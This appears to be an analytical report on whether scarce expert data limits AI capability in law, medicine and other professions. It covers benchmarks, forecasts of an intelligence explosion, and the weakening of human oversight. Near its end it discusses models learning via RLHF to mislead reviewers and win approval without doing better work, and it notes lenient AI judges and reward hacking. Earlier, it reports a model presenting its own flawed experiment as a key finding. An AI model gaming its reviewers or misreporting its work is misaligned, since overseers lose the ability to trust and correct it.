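Riley reports that OpenAI's Astra for Law, which adds a legal search index and instructions to GPT-6 Astra, passed the overall correctness check on 54% of 200 questions from the private validation set of Legal Research Bench. GPT-6 Astra with web search alone passed on 38.7% of the same questions. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort. On questions about case law, Astra for Law also found 24% more of the cases that the lawyers' answers relied on.

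With 200 questions, chance would rarely produce a 15-point gap, so the extra sources and instructions almost certainly helped. But all the material in the index is public, so the ordinary version lacked a good way to find it. The instructions may also have contributed, and the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the index.

Better general models seem to bring the same improvement. The top four entries on the public leaderboard scored about 55% with the benchmark's ordinary search tools, although they may have answered different questions from the 200 that OpenAI used. OpenAI released a new version of its product in November, and OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes that version as a top performer on the benchmark.

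Thomson Reuters connected its own model to Westlaw, its paid legal database, and compared it with leading models that could only search the web. Its system scored higher on both measures, one of which was whether the cited sources supported each claim. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) objected that this tested the sources more than the models, because Thomson Reuters did not give the other models access to Westlaw. The result still suggests that proprietary material improves legal answers, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit a developer could get from a free collection.

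Vals AI came to a similar view in 2025. It found that access to proprietary databases gave products an advantage, even when the databases held mostly public material, but thought the gap might close as general models became able to search the web for longer.

### Complete legal assignments

Lawyers do more than answer research questions, and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests agents on whole assignments. The agent gets a short request, like one a partner might send to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents with the important facts scattered among them. In one task, it must review the contracts of a company that is for sale, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a report for the deal team. Experts write the rubrics, and the agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. In similar tasks that Harvey uses for training, the rubrics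 have about 50 criteria on average.

Harvey published the first scores in May 2026 (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). Two testing companies have since run 120 private tasks with their own software, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* give the results:

| Date | Tester | Best model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
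|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Grupen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 7.1% |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| October 2026 | Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |

The three runs used different software and different AI graders, so the rise from 7% to 27% is only a rough measure of progress. The gap between the last two columns is more informative. The best model in October met nearly every criterion but failed almost three-quarters of the tasks.

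Most of that gap comes from the same arithmetic that makes long runs without an error rare. If errors are independent and equally likely on every criterion, an agent's chance of meeting all of them is:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All of 10 criteria | All of 50 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 54% | 5% |
| 96.3% | 69% | 15% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Gemini 4 Argon passed more tasks than the 15% in the table, probably because its errors cluster in certain tasks and some rubrics are short. To pass nine in ten tasks with 50 criteria each, an agent could miss only about one criterion in 500.

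Whether 96.3% is nearly good enough depends on whether a lawyer checks the work. A partner who reviews every draft can add two missing points in a few minutes, but a client who receives the report directly may never learn that anything is missing. Vals AI says it uses all-pass grading because a partly correct legal answer can read as sound while leaving out a critical point. None of the three runs includes a score for lawyers, and a good junior lawyer's first draft might also miss two points out of fifty.

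### Training on experts' rubrics

The most direct test of the third prediction is to give a model expert training and see whether it improves. Harvey did this in August 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download and modify. The team built about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a client folder and an expert rubric, and trained the model on them with RL. The team used no customer data.

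The trained model, Tenet, passed almost twice as many of LAB's held-out tasks as the original, a gain of nine percentage points. It gained two points on a separate set of contract tasks. Harvey reports that it also did substantially better on two outside tests of legal agents that it had not seen in training. Its scores on tests of legal knowledge hardly changed. For example, its score on the hard questions of one professional-reasoning benchmark rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, which could be due to chance.

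This result is close to what we would expect if the scarce-expertise argument were right. The model already had the textbook knowledge, and training against experts' judgments improved its practical work. The result also shows that developers can get some of that improvement without client files. The 1,750 tasks would cost $1.75 million at $1,000 each, the rate used in the earlier estimate for covering a profession.

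The experiment has weaknesses. The training material mixed expert work with synthetic and public data, so the results don't show how much the experts contributed. The practice assignments also had the same structure as the test. Harvey attributes the gains largely to more detailed answers and better citations, and a model might learn from the rubrics to include more detail without learning why a partner would want it.

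On one of the two outside tests, the untrained Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in the official setup and 67.5% in Harvey's own software. Comparing Tenet with the published 58.8% would therefore make nearly nine points from the software look like a gain from expert training.

In another project, Harvey and a partner company gave a model similar training. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the model met 91.3% of LAB's criteria, more than any other available model at the time, and passed 12.6% of the tasks. Newer general models have since scored well above both figures. In this case, expert training gave the model a lead of some months over general models, which is valuable to a seller of legal software but isn't much of a barrier.

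### Medicine

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in May 2025, is the best-known test of medical conversation. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. For these, 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the model's replies. An AI model grades the replies, and it agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Since physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, no model can be expected to score 100%.

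OpenAI also asked physicians to write replies themselves. When they started from replies by September 2024 models, they improved on those replies, but when they started from replies by April 2025 models, on average they did not. By the physicians' own criteria, then, doctors already had little to add to a model's written reply in spring 2025. The comparison favours the models, because doctors seldom write long answers in a chat window, and answers that cover more points tend to score higher on the criteria.

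A later version, HealthBench Professional, focuses on the questions clinicians ask in their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, adjusted so that models don't gain by writing longer answers. OpenAI ran all the models and used one of its own to grade them. Without a doctor's score on the same cases, we can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra is better or worse than a doctor.

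Trials in real care are better evidence, and some of the strongest come from breast screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

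Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, because screening missed them or they grew quickly, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

Radiologists' skill is partly tacit, since they often cannot explain why a shadow looks wrong. That did not limit this system, because screening programmes store their images, and a biopsy or a later scan eventually shows who had cancer. A developer can therefore train on the outcome without relying on the radiologist's judgment. The system learned from more than 200,000 examinations. Access to those records was restricted, but hospitals in several countries had made them available. The trial tested the AI as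 an aid to radiologists, so it doesn't show how well the system would perform alone.

Language models have helped in ordinary clinics too. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that warned them when their notes suggested a mistake. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. OpenAI took part in the study.

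The results are worse when patients use a model without a clinician. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

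The models had the medical knowledge, but users often left out important details about the patient or did not act on the models' answers. A good doctor gets those details by asking. The study used models from 2024, and a system such as AMIE, which Google trained on medical consultations, might do better.

### Office work across professions

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own jobs, along with the finished product. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which. In September 2025, they judged the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported a share of 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

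These scores differ sharply from the 27% pass rate on LAB, but the tests use different standards. A GDPval grader judges whether the model's work is at least as good as one professional's, which may itself have flaws, while an all-pass rubric requires everything the expert thought necessary. GDPval's tasks are also well specified, so the agent seldom has to work out what the client wants, a part of the job that relies heavily on tacit knowledge.

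SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, built a harder test in November 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own 206 tasks come from 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest, at 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Kan and colleagues describe the legal and financial tasks as extremely difficult, and one version of their ranking gives partial credit to make the scores in those fields informative. But law is not the only hard field, since GPT-6.2 Astra also does badly on the software tasks. Safety filters that block some work in biology and security also lower the overall scores.

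In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria, and that all of their work would have been sent back for revision.

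Hong and colleagues describe some of the failures:

- Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and produced a crowded chart. A human designer with the same assignment drew a clean, simple one.
- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models.
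- The models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

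Much of what the models lacked here is probably tacit. The crowded chart is a small piece of evidence for this, because the model had the examples in front of it and did not pick up what they had in common. Similarly, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick found while using Fable 5.2 that its shortcomings are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe (Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). If people can't easily say what is missing, they will also find it hard to write a criterion for it.

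Even so, Epoch's list of failures is shrinking. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Missing context cannot explain the failures on LAB. The agent has the whole client folder, and Vals AI switches off internet access, so no outside knowledge about the client could improve the work. In real practice, context matters much more, as the study of British patients shows. In OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Harvey's president says that the model writes better drafts when given more context about a case, though this is a customer's testimonial without measurements.

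Harvey measured the value of local knowledge using a fictional law firm's archive of about 100 million tokens. A small model that studied the archive in advance met over 15% more of the criteria when searching for precedents, and used 58% fewer tokens to complete its tasks.

Reliability over long tasks explains more of the failures. In the merger version of LAB, an agent may have 80 million tokens of documents to work through, and no standard system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey let a general model, GLM-5.2, delegate parts of the reading to copies of itself, which brought it to 46.1%. Harvey then trained the model on its own attempts that had covered the documents most thoroughly, and it reached 60.1%. The training included no new instruction from lawyers about mergers, and the improvement came mostly from correcting the model's tendency to delegate too little of the reading.

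Grupen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the steps agents took. Agents that checked a draft and then changed it had a pass rate 1.5 points higher on average, while those that never reviewed their draft had one 1.2 points lower. These differences are large when the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks. Better models may check more often, so checking may not explain the whole difference. But models can learn to check a memo against its sources in any field with long documents.

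Errors in grading affect the scores. Before the October run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that nobody could meet from the private tasks, and these could have made as many as 14% of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. A model can also be marked down for a sensible choice. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to include only the context that matters in its documents, and the company quotes Harvey's head of applied research as saying the model approached legal work as a discerning lawyer would. On LAB, the model passed only 7.08% of the tasks, behind much weaker models. It may have left out points that the rubric requires but a partner would not need.

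Errors that inflate scores are harder to find, because AI judges can be too lenient, as in the reward-hacking experiments, and rubrics can omit important points. High scores on individual criteria therefore probably overstate how good the work is, while the all-pass rate understates how close it is to being usable.

Missing expertise accounts for a smaller but real share of the gap. It is the most plausible explanation for the trouble with conflicting authorities, the weak choices in Epoch's open-ended tasks, and part of what Tenet gained from expert rubrics. It is a poor explanation when an agent fails a merger review because it read too few of the documents.

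### Software, where data are plentiful

Programmers have put an enormous amount of their work online, so software should show how well models perform when expertise is not scarce. The scores below allow a rough comparison between fields. All are for GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded. The legal scores come from Vals AI and the others from OpenAI.

| Field | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
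| Mathematics | FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% |
| Software | DeepSWE | 74.1% |
| Medicine | HealthBench Professional | 63.4% |
| Software | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Software | FrontierCode, main set | 53.3% |
| Law | Legal Research Bench | 39.4% |

The tests differ in difficulty and grading, so ranking the fields by score means little. But plentiful data has not made programming easy for models. Scores on the hardest programming tests are closer to those in legal research than to those in mathematics, and testers keep raising the difficulty as models improve. The model does best in mathematics, although mathematicians have published far less than programmers.

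An agent's ability to check its work may matter more than the quantity of data. A change to a program also usually counts only if it passes every test, but a coding agent can run the program and fix any errors before submitting its work. An agent that writes a memo on a merger can reread the contracts, but it gets no signal if it has missed the clause the law firm partner cares about.

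## What does scarce expertise imply for capability forecasts?

Forecasters usually estimate AI progress by extending a trend they measured on software tasks. The trend applies to law or medicine only if training data and graders become available as quickly in those fields, or if AI systems come to need far fewer examples. Some forecasters think much past progress came from buying data, so they expect other fields to take longer. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then learn the remaining jobs within months. Which group is right depends largely on whether anyone finds a learning method that needs as few examples as a person does.

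### Extending the trend in task length

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon by giving it tasks that skilled people have been timed on and finding the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In the interview *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, METR's head put the horizon at about an hour, up from about 30 minutes seven months earlier and 15 minutes seven months before that.

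The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this trend in its 2025 scenario AI 2027 to estimate when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that writes their research code as well as an expert but much faster and more cheaply. The group assumed that such a system needs an average time horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks, which it equated with six months on real projects.

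Ten working years are about 20,000 hours, so growing from one hour to ten years takes just over 14 doublings, or 8.3 years at seven months each. The forecasters also gave a 40–45% probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, in which case the same growth would take 4.5 years. After that, the scenario moves quickly because it assumes that the superhuman coder makes AI research five times faster.

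### What must hold in law and medicine

METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and a time horizon applies only to the kind of work tested. The same method would give chess programs a horizon of a century today, but that figure would not measure their ability to draft a contract.

The software trend would carry over to law and medicine only if those fields had a similar supply of training tasks and graders, growing at a similar rate. Capability tests would also have to resemble the actual work. Becker, who works at METR, discussed messy data and physical production as work that capability measurements miss, in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity* (Becker, 2025).

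A model's horizon also shrinks as the required success rate rises. When the best model had a one-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, its horizon was about 15 minutes at 80% and under a minute at 99%. Low reliability is a bigger problem in law than in software because failures in law are harder to notice.

Even if law follows the same kind of trend, its speed could differ. Suppose that agents can now do eight-hour tasks in software and two-hour tasks in law, and a forecaster wants to know when they will do tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours:

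| Field | Doubling time | Time until month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| Law, same pace | 7 months | 3.7 years |
| Law, half the pace | 14 months | 7.4 years |

If AI progresses as fast in law as in software, law stays 14 months behind. If it progresses half as fast, the delay grows to almost five years and keeps growing as the tasks get longer. Nobody has measured this rate for law or medicine as carefully as METR has for software.

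### Progress bought as data

Forecasters often extrapolate "algorithmic progress", the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the name is misleading because better data, as well as better algorithms, can cause this fall.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from data. He listed what AI companies now pay for, including near-exact copies of popular websites for agents to practise on and step-by-step records of people carrying out most common tasks. He compared this to the expert-systems era, except that experts now supply worked examples instead of rules. Since companies still need these carefully made examples, he thought, their models must lack a general intelligence's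 core ability to learn. This moved his forecast for general intelligence slightly later.

If Millidge is right, a forecaster can't assume that the software trend will extend to medicine without more spending. Companies would have to pay for much of the progress again, in a field where examples cost more and hospitals can refuse to share their records.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested part of this claim. They trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better datasets cut the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, data account for about two-thirds of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

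That supports Millidge on the importance of data, but not on the role of experts. The datasets improved because researchers collected more of the web and filtered it better, which didn't require doctors or lawyers. Patel and Han also warn that small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones, and that much research on model design went into making very large training runs possible. Their study covers only pretraining, while companies use most of the expert work they buy in later stages.

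### Patel's argument in December 2025

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based a forecast on Millidge's point. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he wrote that AI companies were training models in advance to use web browsers and to build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general AI is not close if they won't. The companies' spending suggested to him that they expected models not to learn this way soon.

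Patel illustrated the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought the reply missed why employers value people. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training programme for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a person learns the local version from a few corrections.

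One response is that AI companies can teach models common skills once and spread the cost over every user. Patel accepted this for tools such as browsers, but he thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to a particular company. He expected AI to take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do.

*The data black hole at the center of AI*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, estimated the gap between how much language people and AI models learn from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, so a model trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as many. Larger models are more sample-efficient, but under a standard formula for how size and data affect performance, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less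 data. The piece also found no clear evidence that training had become more sample-efficient in recent years.

The same essay explains why this inefficiency may not matter for common work. A company can train a model very wastefully on accounting and still profit, because the model then handles billions of sessions. Inefficiency is a bigger problem for a rare surgical procedure, which has few examples to train on and few customers.

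### Tasks that take months to record

AI 2027's superhuman coder would have to work reliably on projects lasting months. Soon after the scenario appeared, critics also objected that developers have almost no complete step-by-step records of such projects, only the finished programs and papers.

Hiring more people produces more recordings but doesn't shorten the time each one takes. If 20,000 people each record a six-month project, none of the recordings is complete for six months. If the model then fails at something the recordings didn't cover, the next round of recording takes another six months. A merger or a course of cancer treatment can last six months or more.

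The length of the delay depends on unsettled questions, such as whether companies can reconstruct projects from old emails and drafts, how many records a model needs, and whether models can learn long projects from shorter ones. It could be a few years or several decades. Harvey's merger-review experiment is evidence for a short delay, because a general model became much better at a very long task by training on its own attempts. But the task was to search documents, and it was long because there was a lot to read, not because it required months of waiting for other people to act.

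### A forecast limited by data collection

The AI researcher Will Depue is more optimistic about current methods. In *A Stargate for Data*, he argues that pretraining and RL are enough to automate most valuable work, and that the speed of automation depends on how fast companies can collect data about that work. He estimates that AI companies spend about $7 billion a year with data suppliers and expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030. He thinks that if training data covered accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as well as it covers programming, models would surely be as good at them as they are at software.

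That comparison is untested. Programs are also easier to check than legal advice, so coverage may not be the only reason models do better at software.

Depue also points out that greater efficiency can't replace data that don't exist, such as undocumented procedures that only an organisation's staff know. He still forecasts a timeline of years rather than decades, because he expects companies to pay to collect this data.

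### Ege Erdil's longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's argument for more expensive training tasks, is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gives more than 50%.

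Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a "software-only singularity", the idea that AI systems could make themselves much better while computing power and the stock of real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider it likely. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their research around 2027, and thinks limitations such as inefficient use of data will then disappear fairly quickly.

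Data is only part of the reason for Erdil's caution. In an earlier podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. Plentiful expert data would therefore bring his forecast forward less than Depue's.

### Forethought's case for a fast catch-up

Forethought agrees that today's methods need too much data to automate every job quickly, but expects AI to invent better methods first. Its argument has five steps:

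1. AI becomes as good as people at AI research. Forethought dates this to the point when a company using only its AI systems would make as much progress as one using only its human researchers.
2. Research speeds up. People and AI are good at different things, so together they might supply ten times as much useful research effort. If half of software progress depends on that effort and half on computing power, software improves about three times as fast, since the square root of 10 is 3.2.
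3. The AI researchers find a learning method that is at least as sample-efficient as a person.
4. They check that it works on unfamiliar tasks. They might develop it on mathematics and programming, then test how fast it learns World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software.
5. Companies use it to learn ordinary jobs from the recordings described earlier, in which 1,000 people per job supply about 300 years of experience in four months.

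Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a burst of research in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more computing power. It guesses that within a year of such a burst, AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries.

### Forethought's concessions

Scarce data could delay the first step, automating AI research. Developers have plenty of code but few records of good research taste, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. If skills learned through RL keep transferring poorly to other tasks, companies may have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Forethought thinks this could cause a significant delay, though it did not examine that phase in detail.

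New techniques would also have little written about them at first. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of articles, answers and programs that use it. If an AI invents a replacement, the only written material at first would be a handful of its own reports. AI systems doing research could then become worse than people at using their own inventions until they generate enough examples or find a better way to learn.

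To train AI beyond the level of the best human work, companies have to construct better data rather than collect it. Forethought expects this to slow every later step by about the same factor, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, and each takes 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if these difficulties more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

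The conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. If the second step took six times as long because such advanced work was hard to check, it would also last six months, and the acceleration would stop. Forethought expects a constant factor because neither step can draw on human work. That is plausible for the cost of making data, but checking could get harder as the work moves further from what people understand.

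Another possible obstacle is that some new methods help only in very large training runs, which would slow progress if computing power stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that the effect is probably small, given how AI companies are likely to measure progress, but asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

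### Will anyone find a sample-efficient learner?

Step 3 is the weakest part of Forethought's argument. People are proof that such learning is possible, but that doesn't show how hard it is to reproduce. Forethought offers four routes:

- It might come from better training algorithms.
- Models might learn more from the material in their context. This already takes far fewer examples than training, though it has serious weaknesses.
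- AI could turn a few real examples into many synthetic ones.
- Researchers could search for an entirely new approach.

Forethought is unsure about the first route because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. It expects some combination of the four routes to work.

In December 2025, Patel thought this very implausible. He doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that human researchers had failed to solve for most of a century. AI systems that also learn inefficiently have since solved mathematical problems that people could not, which has weakened his objection. But a computer can check a proof in full, while nobody has an equally complete test of whether a system will learn a new job well.

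In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a different objection, that greater sample efficiency is useless when the relevant data do not exist. For most jobs, he argues, the record consists of descriptions and advice rather than the work itself. For example, he says Claude can write convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion without playing it especially well. He thinks AI companies can get the missing data only by putting AI to work in the economy, which takes time.

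Forethought could accept much of this, since its last step also collects data from real jobs. The dispute is whether AI can invent the learning method before that step. Reed doubts it, because researchers inside a data centre would lack varied, realistic problems to test the method on. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, so a method could score higher without working better.

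Reed's warning is strongest for skills whose results are hard to check. A company can measure fairly well how fast a system learns an unfamiliar game, but a method that learns quickly from a game's score might learn slowly from a law partner who only says that a draft "isn't quite right". Training on such feedback requires the partner's involvement, and realistic tests require more experts like her.

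Millidge does not expect this gap to last. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he called it unlikely that AI would master every benchmark but never adapt to real work, because models trained with RL already apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Patel's change of view

In November 2026, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had put superintelligence most of a decade away.

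Part of his reason is that AI already speeds up research at the leading companies. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed in a year and attributed most of the gain to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research in August, up from under 1% in February.

The larger reason is AI's progress in mathematics. AI struggled with school competitions in 2024 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, although critics say it still can't ask important new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because a company can use a training method that works in experiments without a deep theory of why it works. He thinks many advances come from persistently combining existing ideas, as the Transformer did, and that AI is already good at this.

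These are good reasons to expect the automation of AI research sooner. They are weaker evidence about whether the resulting models will learn from few examples. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. But as of June he had seen no clear gain in sample efficiency over recent years, so faster progress of the same kind might produce models that know more without learning more efficiently.

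One critic also objected that improving a measure requires defining it well, which takes data and human effort. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has measures that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that data improved mostly through filtering and synthetic examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. His own experiment supports this for pretraining. But expert rubrics improved Harvey's legal model, which is evidence that later training still benefits from specialists.

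### How much the assumptions matter

A simple calculation shows how the camps can agree on the present and still make forecasts that differ by many years. Suppose a model needs 100,000 examples to learn a profession, roughly the number of training tasks in the earlier cost estimate, and companies gather 10,000 a year. If nothing else changes, gathering enough examples takes ten years.

Now suppose that better methods halve the number needed every year. After t years, companies have 10,000 × t examples, and the model needs 100,000 / 2^t. The two are equal when

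10,000 × t = 100,000 / 2^t

which gives t ≈ 2.2 years. By then the companies have about 22,000 examples, and the model needs no more than that. Other assumptions give:

| Examples needed | Examples gathered | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100,000 | 10,000 a year | 10 |
| Stays at 100,000 | Starts at 10,000 a year, growing tenfold every four years | 3.3 |
| Halves every year | 10,000 a year | 2.2 |
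| Falls to 100 after three years | 10,000 a year | 3 |
| Stays at 100,000 | 1,000 a year | 100 |
| Halves every year | 1,000 a year | 4.5 |

Patel's 2025 position is close to the first row, which assumes little improvement in efficiency and slow collection. Depue's forecast for data spending resembles the second row, if ten times the money buys ten times the examples. Forethought's forecast resembles the fourth row, where nearly all the time passes before the learning method arrives and collection hardly matters.

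Guarded expertise affects the last two rows, because confidentiality might cut the supply of examples to a tenth. That cut would add 90 years if the number of examples needed stays fixed, but only 2.3 years if it halves every year. As Reed points out, even a very efficient learner has nothing to learn the job from if there are no examples.

The chance of finding such a method therefore matters more than the exact number of examples. Suppose the wait is three years if someone finds one and ten years otherwise. The average wait is then 8.6 years if the chance of discovery is 20%, and 6.5 years if it is 50%. Erdil and Kokotajlo, respectively, give roughly these odds to a broader event, the arrival of AI that outperforms every human expert.

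The calculation leaves out skill in checking the results, differences in the quality of examples, and transfer from other professions, any of which could change the answer.

### Evidence that would favour one side

Faster progress in software will not show whether scarce expertise limits training, because people on both sides of that question expect it. For instance, OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This is striking evidence of faster pretraining progress, but it comes from the best-documented kind of work, at a company that has all the code it wants.

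More informative evidence would come from fields with few examples:

- **Examples per gain.** Harvey used about 1,750 practice assignments to raise its model's pass rate by nine percentage points. If a newer model got the same gain from 100, the need would be falling quickly. If each new legal skill still took thousands, Millidge's view would look better.
- **Learning something unfamiliar.** A model that mastered a new video game, or an office program absent from its training data, in about as many hours as a person would support Forethought. The test would have to exclude games similar to those it had practised.
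- **Learning inside one firm.** Agents that improved over their first weeks with a law firm, without a special training programme, would answer Patel's macrophage example.
- **The gap between fields.** Law closing in on software on tests with similar grading would favour a shared trend. A widening gap would favour slower forecasts for law, whether the cause was missing examples or poor verifiability.
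- **Spending on experts.** If AI companies bought less expert data while their models kept improving in medicine and law, they would probably have found a substitute. Rising spending is harder to interpret, because a company would also buy more data if each example had become more useful.

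## Does scarce expertise weaken human oversight of AI?

Scarce expertise weakens oversight in some fields, probably more than it limits what AI can do there. An expert has perhaps 40 hours a week to review the work of a model that can run in any number of copies. Reviewers who lack time or skill approve many wrong answers, and a model trained on their approval can learn to get more of it without improving at the work. AI models that critique answers, and similar methods, help experts review more work, but showing that these methods are effective also requires expert judgments.

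### Judging work takes some of the skill of doing it

Human oversight means that people can tell whether an AI system's work is sound, and can correct or stop the system if it isn't. Suppose an agent reports on the contracts of a company that the merger lawyer's client wants to buy. A trainee can check that every quotation matches its source, but would find it much harder to notice that the report leaves out the one supply contract that matters, because nothing on the page is wrong. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what a good report would contain, which is a large part of what she would need to know to write one.

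Reviewers' mistakes also affect training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgments of a model's answers, trains a second model to predict those judgments, and uses the predictions to score the first model's answers during training. If reviewers tend to overlook one kind of error, training does not discourage it and may reward errors that look convincing.

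Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could see when the judges were wrong.

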